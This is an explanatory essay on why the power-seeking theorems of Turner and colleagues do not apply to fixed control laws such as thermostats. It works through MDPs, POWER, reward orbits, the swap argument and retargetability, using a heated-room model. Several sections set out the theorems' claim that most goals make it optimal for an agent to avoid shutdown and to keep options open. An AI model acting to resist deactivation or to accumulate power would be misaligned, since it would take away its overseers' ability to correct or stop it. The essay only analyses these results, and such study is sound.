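# Why formal power-seeking theorems do not apply to fixed feedback control laws

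## Feedback control laws and decision processes: the background

A feedback control law is a rule that turns each measurement of a system into an action on that system, such as "heat if the room is below 20 °C". Thermostats, cruise controls, toilet-tank floats and the governors on old steam engines all work by such rules. Often the rule is fixed, meaning that it never changes. A thermostat left at 20 °C applies the same rule to the room for as long as it has power.

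Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about the best possible behaviour for a given goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known result, that in many environments most goals, in a technical sense of "most", make it optimal to stay switched on and keep options open. The theorems do not apply to a thermostat, even though it also stays on and acts indefinitely. Explaining why requires some terms from control engineering, the field that studies devices like thermostats, and some from the theory of sequential decisions, which the theorems use.

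### The feedback loop

In the terminology of the University of Illinois lecture course *ECE 486 Control Systems*, the plant is the system under control, sensors measure the quantity of interest, actuators act on the plant, and the controller turns sensor signals into actuator signals. The control law is the rule the controller uses to do this. For a heated room, the plant is the room, the sensor is a thermometer and the actuator is a heater. The setpoint is the value the controller is meant to hold, here 20 °C.

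Suppose the setpoint is 20 °C and the thermometer reads 19.4 °C. The controller compares the two and switches the heater on because the room is too cold. The room warms, but the next reading, 19.7 °C, is still below the setpoint, so the heater stays on. At 20.1 °C the controller switches the heater off, the room cools, and the cycle repeats. This is feedback because every action changes the next measurement. The controller needs no information about why the temperature changed. It switches the heater on when an open door lowers the reading below the setpoint and off when the arrival of ten guests raises it above the setpoint, without representing doors or guests.

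Åström and Hägglund (2006), in *Advanced PID Control*, describe the simplest such law, on-off control. With x for the measured temperature and u for the heater's output, it is

u = u_max if x < setpoint

u = u_min if x > setpoint

For a plain heater, u_max is full power and u_min is zero. The law always applies the largest correction available, so the temperature tends to overshoot in both directions and oscillate around the setpoint. The law also does not specify what happens at exactly 20 °C. A common modification is hysteresis, which uses two separate thresholds. For example, the heater turns on below 19.5 °C, turns off above 20.5 °C, and keeps its current state in between.

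Proportional control avoids the overreaction by matching the size of the correction to the size of the error:

u = -k(x - setpoint)

Here k is a positive number, the gain. A room half a degree too cold gets half as much heat as a room one degree too cold. (When the room is too warm the formula gives a negative u, and since a heater cannot cool, a real one stops at zero.)

This law also has a flaw, which is that on a cold day the room settles below the setpoint. At exactly 20 °C the formula gives no heat, but the room needs steady heat to stay at that temperature. The temperature therefore falls until the error is large enough for the formula to supply heat as fast as the room loses it. Suppose the room loses h units of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors, the outdoor temperature is 0 °C, and k is 9h. The temperature x settles where heat in equals heat out, so 9h(20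 - x) = hx, which gives x = 18, or 2 °C below the setpoint. If it were 10 °C outdoors, the room would settle at 19 °C. Engineers call the gap between the setpoint and the settled temperature the offset.

Integral control removes the offset by making the heater's output proportional to the error added up over time. While the room is too cold, the sum keeps growing and the heat grows with it, so the temperature can settle only where the error is zero. Most industrial controllers combine these ideas. According to Åström and Hägglund, more than 95 percent of process control loops are of the PID type, which adds together proportional, integral and derivative terms. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing.

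Proportional control is much older than electronics. At the end of the 1780s, James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton began fitting steam engines with a centrifugal governor. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* recounts that Boulton had seen a similar device controlling the millstones at the Albion Mill in London. 507 Movements' *Movement 161* shows the mechanism. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When it speeds up, the balls move outward and raise a slide that narrows the opening of the regulating valve; when it slows down, they move inward and the opening widens. The governor had the same offset as the room above, and in the language of the time it could only "moderate" an engine, not regulate it. Even so, more than 75,000 had been installed in England by 1868, according to the University of Illinois notes. The sensor, control law and actuator are one linkage. The law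 is set by the lengths of the arms and the weight of the balls, and no part of the device can be identified as a calculation or a plan.

### A control law is one policy

The theorems are stated in terms of Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP is a model made of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states given an action. Its vocabulary translates nearly word for word into that of control engineering. In a footnote to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards), Sutton and Barto (2018) explain that they write "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' terms "controller", "plant" and "control signal" because more readers know the first three.

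A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. In the rule "heat if below 20 °C", the states are temperatures and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The rule assigns "on" to every temperature below 20 °C and "off" to all others. A fixed control law is therefore one of the many possible policies for the same system.

This requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future, which is what "Markov" means. For the plain on-off law, the temperature is enough, at least in a simple model of the room. With hysteresis, the state must also include whether the heater was already on, because the action at 20 °C depends on it. For integral control, the state must include the accumulated error. With these additions, the law is again a single table that never changes, so a controller with memory can be just as fixed as one without.

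The reward function adds a goal by assigning each state a number that expresses how good it is to be there. Sutton and Barto treat an agent's aim as getting as much reward as possible in the long run, not just at the next step. In a game of chess, one can add up the rewards until the game ends. A regulator's work has no natural end, and Sutton and Barto call this kind of task a continuing task, with ongoing process control as an example. A plain sum doesn't work for these tasks, because one unit of reward per step and half a unit per step both add up to infinity.

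The discount rate, written γ, repairs this. It is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its face value. The value of following a policy from a state s₀, through the states s₁, s₂ and so on, is then

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + ...

averaged over the possible outcomes if chance plays a part. With γ = 0.9, one unit of reward at every step for ever is worth 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10, and half a unit is worth 5. A γ near 1 gives the distant future almost full weight, while a γ near 0 leaves little besides the immediate reward.

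A policy is optimal for a given reward function and discount rate if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state. At least one optimal policy always exists, and there may be several. If every state earns the same reward, all policies are optimal because the agent's actions don't affect the total.

### A heated room with an off switch

A heated room can be modelled with four states: 18 °C, 20 °C, 22 °C, and Off, which means the controller has permanently lost power. At each temperature the controller has four actions. It can hold that temperature, move to either of the other two in one step, or move to Off. Every action from Off leads back to Off, so Turner and colleagues call it a terminal state. The three temperatures are not terminal because the controller can leave them, although it can also stay at any of them indefinitely.

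This model is cruder than the one with heaters and thresholds. "Move to 22 °C" stands for however much switching on and off it takes to get there. Sutton and Barto allow for this kind of simplification. In their account, the steps of an MDP need not be equal intervals of clock time, and in their example of a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria, the actions are target temperatures that lower-level controllers reach using the heating elements. The modeled room also has no weather or noise. An ordinary wall thermostat has no action that cuts its own power, but the model includes one so that there is a choice between staying on and shutting down.

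There are four possible actions at each of three temperatures and nothing to decide in Off, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 meaningfully different policies. The thermostat is the policy that heats the room from 18 °C to 20 °C, holds it at 20 °C, and lets it cool from 22 °C to 20 °C.

We can now add rewards, with the room starting at 20 °C and γ = 0.9. If 20 °C earns one unit per step and the other states earn nothing, the thermostat's policy is optimal, because holding 20 °C for ever is worth 10 and no policy does better. If only 22 °C earns the reward, an optimal policy moves there at once and stays, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the thermostat's policy is worth 0. If only Off earns the reward, an optimal policy shuts down immediately.

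### The informal claim about power and shutdown

Before there were any theorems, Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that agents with very different goals would end up seeking many of the same things. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, where a drive is a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so if it takes the actions most likely to serve its goal, it will try to prevent that. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would help with such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents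 are likely to pursue them.

A regulator such as a thermostat is a natural test of how far Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies. Nobody expects a thermostat to defend its off switch or stockpile fuel, and nobody thinks this is because its designers counteracted a tendency to do so. Yet on a quick reading the argument should cover it. The argument begins with a goal that extends some way into the future, and keeping a room at 20 °C is a goal that can extend indefinitely and that a thermostat cannot achieve without power.

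Omohundro and Bostrom could both reply that an on-off thermostat is not intelligent in their sense. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thermostat compares two numbers. Its only sensor is a thermometer, and it does not predict what will happen to the room if someone unplugs it.

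Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's wording combines. The first is that certain things would raise the chances of achieving many different goals, and the second is that many agents will actually pursue those things. Thorstad observes that many arguments from the first claim to the second assume agents that have goals and optimise them, though Thorstad's own objection is that agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. A thermostat fits the first claim but not the second, since an uninterrupted power supply would help it keep the room at 20 °C, but it does nothing to secure one.

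The thermostat's behavior does not settle whether a formal version of the thesis applies to it. In the heated room, its policy never takes the action that leads to Off, which could look like avoiding shutdown. The same is true of 27 of the 64 policies, including one that cycles pointlessly from 18 to 20 to 22 °C and back. Turner and colleagues took optimal policies as the formal counterpart of highly intelligent agents. The thermostat's law is a policy, and it is optimal for at least one reward function, so the terminology alone does not exclude it.

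## What the power-seeking theorems prove, step by step

The thermostat's law is one of 64 policies for the heated room, and the power-seeking theorems concern all 64 together. For each goal, Turner and colleagues compare the best result any policy can get by first making one choice with the best result any policy can get by first making another. They then count the goals for which each choice leads to the better result.

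### Policies as counts of visits

A policy and a starting state together settle how often the agent visits each state. Turner and colleagues record this as a visit distribution, a discounted count in which a visit t steps from now adds γ^t to a state's total. Suppose the heated room starts at 18 °C and γ = 0.9. The thermostat's policy spends the first step at 18 °C and every later step at 20 °C, so its visit distribution is

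18 °C: 1, 20 °C: 9, 22 °C: 0, Off: 0

where the 9 is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on. The counts add up to 1/(1 - γ) = 10 for every policy. Policies differ only in how they divide those ten visits among the states.

A policy's value is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward. If the reward per step is 5 at 18 °C and 2 at 20 °C, the thermostat's policy has a value of 1 × 5 + 9 × 2 = 23. With f as the list of counts and r as the list of rewards, the value is the dot product f · r.

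F(s) is the set of visit distributions that policies can produce from state s. From 20 °C, F(s) has 16 members rather than 64, because policies that differ only in states they never visit produce the same counts. From Off, which is terminal, the only member is ten visits to Off.

The optimal value of a state is the largest product available:

V*(s) = maximum of f · r over all f in F(s)

Some members of F(s) never affect this maximum. If an agent can hold either 20 °C or 22 °C, switching between them never yields more reward than holding whichever temperature has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such members dominated and can ignore them in their proofs.

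### POWER as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small environment of eight states: Start, End, a left gate, L1, L2, a right gate, R1 and R2. From Start the agent can move to End, which is terminal, or to either gate. The left gate leads to L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but L2 leads only back to L1. The right gate leads to R1 and R2, where the agent can stay in either state or move between them. No path leads back to Start or from one side to the other.

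An agent in R1 seems to have more control over its future than an agent in End, and POWER is meant to measure the difference. Its definition is

POWER(s) = (1 - γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) - R(s)]

where the average runs over reward functions R drawn from some probability distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the first step, which the agent receives whatever it does. The remaining visits add up to γ/(1 - γ), so multiplying by (1 - γ)/γ turns the total back into a reward per step. Without that factor the number would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

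V*(s) is a maximum over policies, so the calculation finds the best policy for each reward function before averaging. POWER therefore depends on the state, the environment, the discount rate and the distribution of reward functions, but not on the policy the agent actually follows.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In End the agent can only stay, so it gets End's reward at every step. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of End is 1/2.

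In R1 the agent can stay or move to R2 and stay there, so at every later step it gets the larger of two random numbers. The chance that both numbers are below x is x², so the larger one averages 2/3, which is the POWER of R1.

L1 lies in between. If L2's reward is larger than L1's, the agent can collect it only every other step. The agent therefore gets the larger of the two rewards on odd-numbered steps and L1's reward on even-numbered steps. This gives (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.588 when γ = 0.9.

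The same method works for the heated room. From any of the three temperatures the agent can reach all four states in one step and stay there. The average of the largest of four random numbers is 4/5, so each temperature has a POWER of 0.8, while Off has 0.5. (States that lead to each other in one step always have nearly equal POWER when γ is close to 1.)

Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. By this definition, holding the room at 20 °C seeks more POWER than shutting down, whatever kind of device takes the action.

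These rankings depend on the distribution of rewards. If we replace the uniform distribution with one that always assigns a reward of 1 to End and 0 to every other state, End has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. To claim that R1 is more powerful than End in general, we need either a reason to prefer one distribution or an argument that doesn't depend on choosing one. Turner and colleagues give the second kind of argument.

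### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems use the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all versions obtained by reassigning the same rewards to different states. In the eight-state environment, a reward function that assigns 1 to End and 0 to every other state has an orbit of eight versions, one for each state that could have the 1. If all eight states have different rewards, the orbit has 8 × 7 × ... × 1 = 40,320 versions.

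A statement such as "going right is at least as good as going left for most reward functions" then has an exact meaning. It is true if every reward function's orbit contains at least as many versions for which right is strictly better as versions for which left is strictly better. Ties don't count toward either number.

This definition is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" in one way, since an even split satisfies it, and so does an orbit that consists only of ties. Turner and colleagues exclude the even split by adding conditions under which the reverse statement is false. The definition is stronger than the everyday meaning in another way, because it must hold within every orbit separately, including the orbits of unusual reward functions.

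The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which we can shuffle in the same way. The uniform distribution above treats all states alike, so shuffling leaves it unchanged and its orbit has one member. For any distribution that shuffling leaves unchanged, a "most" result becomes an ordinary inequality.

The count weights every version equally. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. So a result that holds for three quarters of an orbit does not mean that the next system has a 75 percent chance of behaving that way.

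### The swap argument

All the proofs depend on comparing two sets of options, the first of which contains a copy of the second. This means that swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution in the second set into one in the first.

In the eight-state environment, going left offers four visit distributions. The agent can enter L1 or L2 first, and after that it can either settle in L1 or keep alternating. Going right offers six. Swapping the left gate with the right gate, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2 turns the four left distributions into four of the six right ones. In the other two, the agent settles in R2. These have no counterpart on the left because the agent cannot stay in L2.

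Let Left(R) be the most the agent can get by going left under the reward function R, and Right(R) the most it can get by going right. Let R′ be the reward function after the swap, so that R1 has L1's old reward, L1 has R1's, and so on. The proof has four steps.

1. If we swap the states in both a visit distribution and a reward function, their product stays the same. Every left option under R therefore has a counterpart on the right that is worth exactly as much under R′. It follows that Left(R) ≤ Right(R′).
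2. Swapping twice restores the original rewards. The same reasoning, starting from R′, gives Left(R′) ≤ Right(R).
3. Suppose that left is strictly better under R, so that Right(R) < Left(R). Putting the inequalities together gives Left(R′) ≤ Right(R) < Left(R) ≤ Right(R′). Right is strictly better under R′.
4. Two different reward functions are still different after the swap. Each version in an orbit that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, and the versions that favour left cannot be in the majority.

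For example, let γ = 0.9, and let L1 have reward 10, R1 reward 4, R2 reward 6 and all other states reward 0. The agent needs two steps to reach any of these states, so settling in one gives 8.1 discounted visits. The best left option is to settle in L1, which is worth 81. The best right option is to settle in R2, which is worth 48.6, so left is better. After the swap, R1 has reward 10, L1 has reward 4 and L2 has reward 6. Settling in R1 is now worth 81. The best left option is now to alternate between L2 and L1, which is worth about 40.9, so right is better. The four values are in the order step 3 requires: 40.9 ≤ 48.6 < 81 ≤ 81.

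The argument does not work in the other direction, because right can be better both before and after the swap. Suppose the reward is 10 in L2, 6 in R2 and zero in all other states. Right has a value of 48.6 and left about 42.6, because the agent can collect the 10 only every other step but can stay in R2 and collect the 6 every step. After the swap, the reward is 10 in R2 and 6 in L2, and right is better again, with a value of 81 against about 25.6 for left. Cases like this exist because the agent has the extra option of staying in R2, and they make right better under more reward assignments than left.

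### Proposition 6.9: keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 generalizes this argument. Suppose that in state s, the options available after action a contain a copy of those available after action b. Turner and colleagues then prove two results, each for every discount rate.

- Action a seeks at least as much POWER as action b for most distributions of rewards, provided that b never leads back to s.
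- Action a is optimal at least as often as action b for most reward functions, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those two actions in s.

The proviso in the second result keeps a third option from affecting the comparison between left and right. In the eight-state environment, the agent could also go to End, but the swap does not change End's reward. So if going left was better than going to End before the swap, going right is better than going to End after it. This might not hold if a third action also led to states whose rewards had changed.

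Turner gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. Before going to the grocery store, you can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. Ending the friendship removes the lift but leaves all your other ways of getting there, so for most goals staying on good terms is at least as good.

Turner also told Filan that this kind of match is delicate, since the smaller set of options has to fit exactly into the larger one. The match fails even in the eight-state environment. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes to End makes one visit to Start and nine discounted visits to End. An agent that goes right must first pass through the gate, so no option on the right has nine discounted visits to a single state. The options on the right therefore contain no copy of the End option, and Proposition 6.9 does not settle whether the agent should go right or go to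 End. This is the comparison we would most like to make, because models usually represent shutdown as a terminal state like End.

### Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14: avoiding shutdown in the long run

The obstacle disappears if the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. A single step through a gate then makes no difference, and all that matters is where the agent ends up. To describe this, Turner and colleagues multiply each visit distribution by 1 - γ, so that the counts become shares adding up to 1, and let γ approach 1. They call the results recurrent state distributions. There are six from Start, because the agent can spend all its time in End, L1, R1 or R2, or split its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2.

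Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and neither shares any states with the remaining undominated outcomes, then for most reward functions the larger set is at least as likely to contain an outcome with the highest average reward. Unlike Proposition 6.9, the theorem does not require the routes to the outcomes to match, so it applies to many more environments.

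Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. For most reward functions, the other long-run outcomes taken together are optimal at least as often as staying in that state. If the agent can choose among at least three such states, the reverse does not hold.

A reward function that gives 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere has eight versions, one for each state. Going to End is best in the one version that rewards End, and a mistake in the four that reward L1, L2, R1 or R2. The other three versions reward Start or one of the gates, where the agent cannot stay, so every long-run average is zero and the outcomes tie.

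The shutdown result needs one more step. An agent can never leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so if most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else, they also make it optimal never to enter. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies, those with the highest long-run average reward, tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments.

The corollary has a milder consequence for a state that the agent can leave. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot idling at the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to stay there for ever, but they may well pass through.

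The heated room shows how even-handed the corollary is. Give its four states four different rewards, which makes 24 versions. Starting from 20 °C, the agent does best by going straight to the state with the highest reward and staying there. Six versions put the highest reward on Off, so the other 18 make it optimal to keep running. But six versions put it on 20 °C, so 18 also make it optimal to leave 20 °C. A thermostat that holds 20 °C indefinitely avoids shutdown, as an optimal policy would for three quarters of the orbit, and it does so by a policy that is optimal for only one quarter. (Because every state is one step away, these counts hold for any γ between 0 and 1 as well as for long-run averages.)

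Turner and colleagues give a larger example, the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the game's rules but discard its score, and they treat each game-over screen, which shows the final position, as a separate terminal state. A player about to run into a ghost can reach one such screen by dying now, or thousands of other long-run outcomes by staying alive. Most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

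This depends on how the model represents death. Filan asked what would happen if the game always ended with the same blank screen. Turner answered that average-optimal policies would then not necessarily tend to stay alive, because all games that end would lead to the same state, removing the variety of endings that favoured survival. For such cases, Turner suggested looking at agents that discount the future slightly. That requires a separate argument. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so for γ close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

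### When gaining power is a detour

An action that leads to a state with higher POWER can be less likely to be optimal, so these results do not imply that optimal policies always go where POWER is highest. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with access to three final outcomes, and another leads to a state with access to only two of the same three. With uniform random rewards and γ = 1, the POWER of the first state is 3/4 and that of the second is 2/3. Yet the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

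Turner explained the reason to Filan with an example in which you can teleport to anywhere on Earth except one place. By spending an extra step, you could upgrade your device to reach that place too. The upgrade increases your power, but unless you want to go to the missing place, you do better to skip the upgrade and leave at once.

Unlike the upgrade, a fork has two branches that each lead to outcomes the other cannot reach. If one branch's long-run outcomes contain a copy of the other's, Theorem 6.13 shows that the branch with more outcomes tends to be average-optimal, and a companion result shows that it also tends to have more POWER. Shutdown is a fork because an agent that has shut down can no longer reach any other outcome.

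### Retargetability: the argument without optimality

Every result so far assumes that the agent finds an optimal policy, which real agents rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They simplify Pac-Man to three final outcomes: a nearby ghost kills the player, the player survives and finishes with an apple, or the player survives and finishes with a cherry. A decision procedure takes a parameter and returns the probability of choosing each outcome. For a procedure that maximises utility, the parameter is the list of the utilities of the three outcomes.

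Starting from utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the complete orbit has six rows:

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

Two orderings favour death and four favour survival. Swapping the utilities of death and the apple turns each ordering that favours death into one that favours survival, and so does swapping the utilities of death and the cherry. The four resulting orderings are all different, so the ratio is exactly two to one.

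Turner and Tadepalli noticed that this count uses only one fact about maximisation, that swapping the utilities moves the choice. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes, here death, and B the larger set, here the two fruits. A parameter favours A if it makes the procedure likelier to choose from A than from B, and favours B if the reverse is true. Their Definition 3.3 calls a procedure simply retargetable from A to B if a single shuffle turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. Step 4 of the swap argument then works as before, so B is at least as likely as A for most parameters.

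Under Definition 3.5, a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every orbit has n shuffles that meet three conditions.

- Each shuffle turns any parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
- The shuffled parameter is still one that the procedure accepts.
- Different shuffles never produce the same parameter from parameters that favour A.

By Theorem 3.6, at least n times as many parameters in every orbit favour B as favour A. In the proof, each parameter that favours A produces n that favour B, and the third condition ensures that none of these is counted twice. Pac-Man with two fruits has n = 2. The heated room has n = 3 because Off can swap rewards with any of the three temperatures, which matches the earlier count of 18 to 6.

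Turner and colleagues had left open whether having more options makes the tendency stronger. This result shows that it does, in proportion. If going right offers 500 copies of the options available by going left, then, ignoring ties, right is better for at least 500 times as many versions in each orbit as left is.

Turner and Tadepalli show that many procedures other than maximisation qualify. One of them chooses the outcome with the lowest utility. Death has the lowest utility in two of the six rows, so this procedure also chooses survival in the other four. Another procedure, satisficing, chooses at random among outcomes that are good enough, such as those with a utility of at least 3. When death has utility 0, it always picks a fruit. In the other four rows, it chooses between death and one fruit with equal probability. Survival is therefore more likely in two rows, death is more likely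 in none, and four are ties, which satisfies the definition of "most". Turner and Tadepalli also prove a general result for any procedure whose probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided the larger set contains copies of the smaller set and the shuffles leave the full menu of options unchanged.

A procedure that ignores the utilities and picks each of the three outcomes with probability 1/3 meets Definition 3.3 trivially. It survives two thirds of the time in every row, so death is never the more likely result and a shuffle has nothing to reverse. A procedure that always picks death does not meet the definition, because no shuffle changes its choice.

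### What is proved and what is conjectured

All of these theorems concern sets of options in a model that someone has already written down. Money, fuel and computers do not appear in them, so a resource affects the results only if having it changes which states the agent can reach and how quickly.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents in the environment. A proof would have to show that, in a broad class of realistic environments, the options of an agent with more resources contain copies of the options of an agent with fewer. It would also have to rule out detours, since gathering resources takes time and, like the teleporter upgrade, may not be worth it for most goals. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether or when POWER-seeking policies disempower other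 agents.

Turner and colleagues also prove that most reward functions make it average-optimal to avoid a terminal state when enough other long-run outcomes are available. They infer from this that real agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if that were physically possible. This inference requires the real situation to resemble the model, in that shutdown is a terminal state and the agent has actions that prevent it. They caution that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

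The tendency also depends on the kind of objective. Turner told Filan that it disappears when objectives can assign a separate score to every complete history of actions and observations in a deterministic environment. Each possible first action then begins equally many histories, so no first action leaves more options open than another, and equally many objectives favour each one.

The swap argument can also fail when the class of objectives is narrow. Suppose every objective allowed in the heated room has the form "stay as close as possible to a setpoint". With a setpoint of 18 °C, the order of preference among the temperatures is 18, 20, 22. Swapping the rewards of 20 °C and 22 °C gives the order 18, 22, 20, which no setpoint produces. The swapped objective is outside the class, so we cannot count it. An optimal policy might still avoid shutdown for every objective in the class, but that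 would need a direct proof.

### What the proofs need

1. **A procedure that takes an objective as input.** The proofs compare what the same procedure does with different versions of an objective. This can be a reward function, a list of utilities or some other parameter, but there has to be something to shuffle.

2. **A choice among several policies that depends on the objective.** In the original theorems this is the maximum over F(s). In the later ones it is any retargetable choice. A procedure that favours the larger set whatever the objective also satisfies the definition, but then the result adds nothing to what was already known about it.

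3. **An environment with unequal sets of options.** One choice must give access to a copy of what the other offers, and to something more if the tendency is to be stronger than an even split.

4. **A class of objectives that survives shuffling.** The swapped version of an objective has to be one that the procedure could also have received. Otherwise the partner that the proof relies on is missing from the count.

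5. **Finitely many states.** Turner and colleagues prove their results for finite MDPs in which the agent observes the full state. Turner and Tadepalli do not assume a finite environment in Theorem 3.6, but they report that they do not see how to apply it to partially observable processes with infinitely many states.

6. **For the general result on shutdown, average reward over the long run.** With discounting, the routes to the outcomes have to match as well as the outcomes themselves. They do in the heated room, where every state is one step away, but not in the eight-state environment, where a gate stands between Start and every alternative to End.

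## A fixed law gives the same behaviour for every reward function

The power-seeking proofs assume a procedure that takes an objective as input and makes a choice that depends on it. A thermostat fixed at 20 °C follows a rule with only a measured temperature, a threshold and an action, so it does not take a reward function as input. The theorems therefore do not apply to the thermostat, even in the four-state model of the heated room, which meets all their other conditions.

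### A constant function

Turner and Tadepalli write p(X | θ) for the probability that a procedure brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. In the heated room, the outcomes are the four states in which the room can end up, and the parameter is a reward function R. If the four rewards are all different, an optimiser has

p(Off | R) = 1 if Off has the highest reward, and 0 otherwise

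while the thermostat has

p(Off | R) = 0 for every R

p(20 °C | R) = 1 for every R

We need to know R to predict what the optimiser will do, but not to predict what the thermostat will do. The thermostat's p is a constant function of R, just as f(x) = 5 is a constant function of x.

The thermostat's control law and an optimal policy can both be written as a table that gives an action for each state, which for the thermostat is the temperature. Turner and colleagues define the set of optimal policies as a function of the reward function R and the discount rate, so a different R can produce a different table. The thermostat's table is optimal for some reward functions, but it stays the same when we replace them with others.

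Turner and colleagues also define the optimality probability of an action as the chance that some optimal policy takes that action under a randomly drawn reward function. With uniform random rewards, cutting the power from 20 °C has an optimality probability of 1/4. The definition does not refer to the device on the wall, so the figure is 1/4 whether that device is an optimiser, a thermostat or a light switch.

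### Counting the 24 orderings

Rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. As before, an optimiser starting from 20 °C stays on in 18 of these and shuts down in the other 6. The thermostat holds 20 °C in all 24, which earns the highest possible reward in the 6 cases where 20 °C has a reward of 3 and the lowest possible in the 6 where it has a reward of 0.

Suppose that Off has a reward of 3 and 20 °C has a reward of 0, and we swap the two. By the swap argument, the best result available from staying on is now better than shutting down, whatever device controls the heater. This predicts a device's behaviour only if the device does what is best. The optimiser does, so the swap changes its behaviour from shutting down to holding 20 °C. The thermostat holds 20 °C both before and after the swap.

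Averaged over the 24 reward assignments, staying on has the same value as shutting down. With γ = 0.9, every policy makes ten discounted visits in total. The thermostat makes all ten at 20 °C, while a device that cuts the power at once makes one at 20 °C and nine in Off. Each state's reward averages 1.5 over the assignments, so every policy has an average value of 15, however it divides its visits.

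Now let the choice of policy depend on the rewards. If the device has to shut down at once, there is nothing left to choose, and the average is still 15. If it has to stay on, it can settle at whichever of the three temperatures has the highest reward. That reward averages 2.75, which brings the average value to 26.25. Staying on is therefore worth an extra 11.25 to a procedure that picks a temperature according to the rewards, and nothing extra to a fixed law. (POWER depends on the same choice. If we replaced the maximum in its definition with any single policy, uniform random rewards would give every state a score of 1/2, the same as Off.)

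### The stubborn rule and the random rule

Two of the Pac-Man rules ignored the utilities. One picked an outcome at random and met Definition 3.3, while the other always picked death and did not meet it. Turner and Tadepalli call these rules random and stubborn, and also apply them to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. They put one of the player's five possible first actions, "down", in the smaller set, A, and the other four (up, left, right and jump) in the larger set, B.

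The random rule is again trivially retargetable from A to B, and the stubborn rule, which here always picks "down", is not.

The two rules get different verdicts because they favour different sets. Both are constant functions of the parameter, so they don't differ in how they respond to goals. A rule that always jumped would be just as unresponsive to the parameter, but it would count as retargetable from A to B.

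This happens because the requirement in the definition covers only parameters that favour A, which the shuffle must turn into ones that favour B. If no parameter favours A, there are none to turn, so the requirement is met vacuously.

The thermostat is a case of this. Let A be Off and let B be the three temperatures. No reward function makes the thermostat choose Off, so it is vacuously retargetable from Off to the temperatures. It even satisfies the n-fold version of the definition for every n. By Theorem 3.6, the number of orderings in which it stays on is then at least n times the number in which it shuts down, or

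24 ≥ n × 0

which is true for n = 3 and also for n = 1,000,000. For the optimiser the corresponding inequality is 18 ≥ n × 6. That is true up to n = 3 and false from n = 4, so there the number measures something.

Next, let A be 20 °C and let B be the other two temperatures and Off. This is again one outcome against three, and the optimiser again favours B in 18 of the 24 orderings. The thermostat favours A in all 24, so here it is a stubborn rule and the theorem does not cover it. If the thermostat's staying on were an instance of the general tendency, it should also leave 20 °C for most reward functions. It never leaves 20 °C, so its agreement with the theorem about Off is a coincidence.

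A fixed law that cuts the power at the first step gives the opposite results. It is stubborn with respect to Off, and adding more possible room temperatures would not make it more likely to stay on.

Saying that the theorems do not apply to a fixed law is therefore slightly imprecise. Some fixed laws satisfy the definition and some do not, but the theorems add no information in either case. We have to find out what a fixed law does before we can tell whether it satisfies the definition, and the theorem's conclusion is then already part of what we found.

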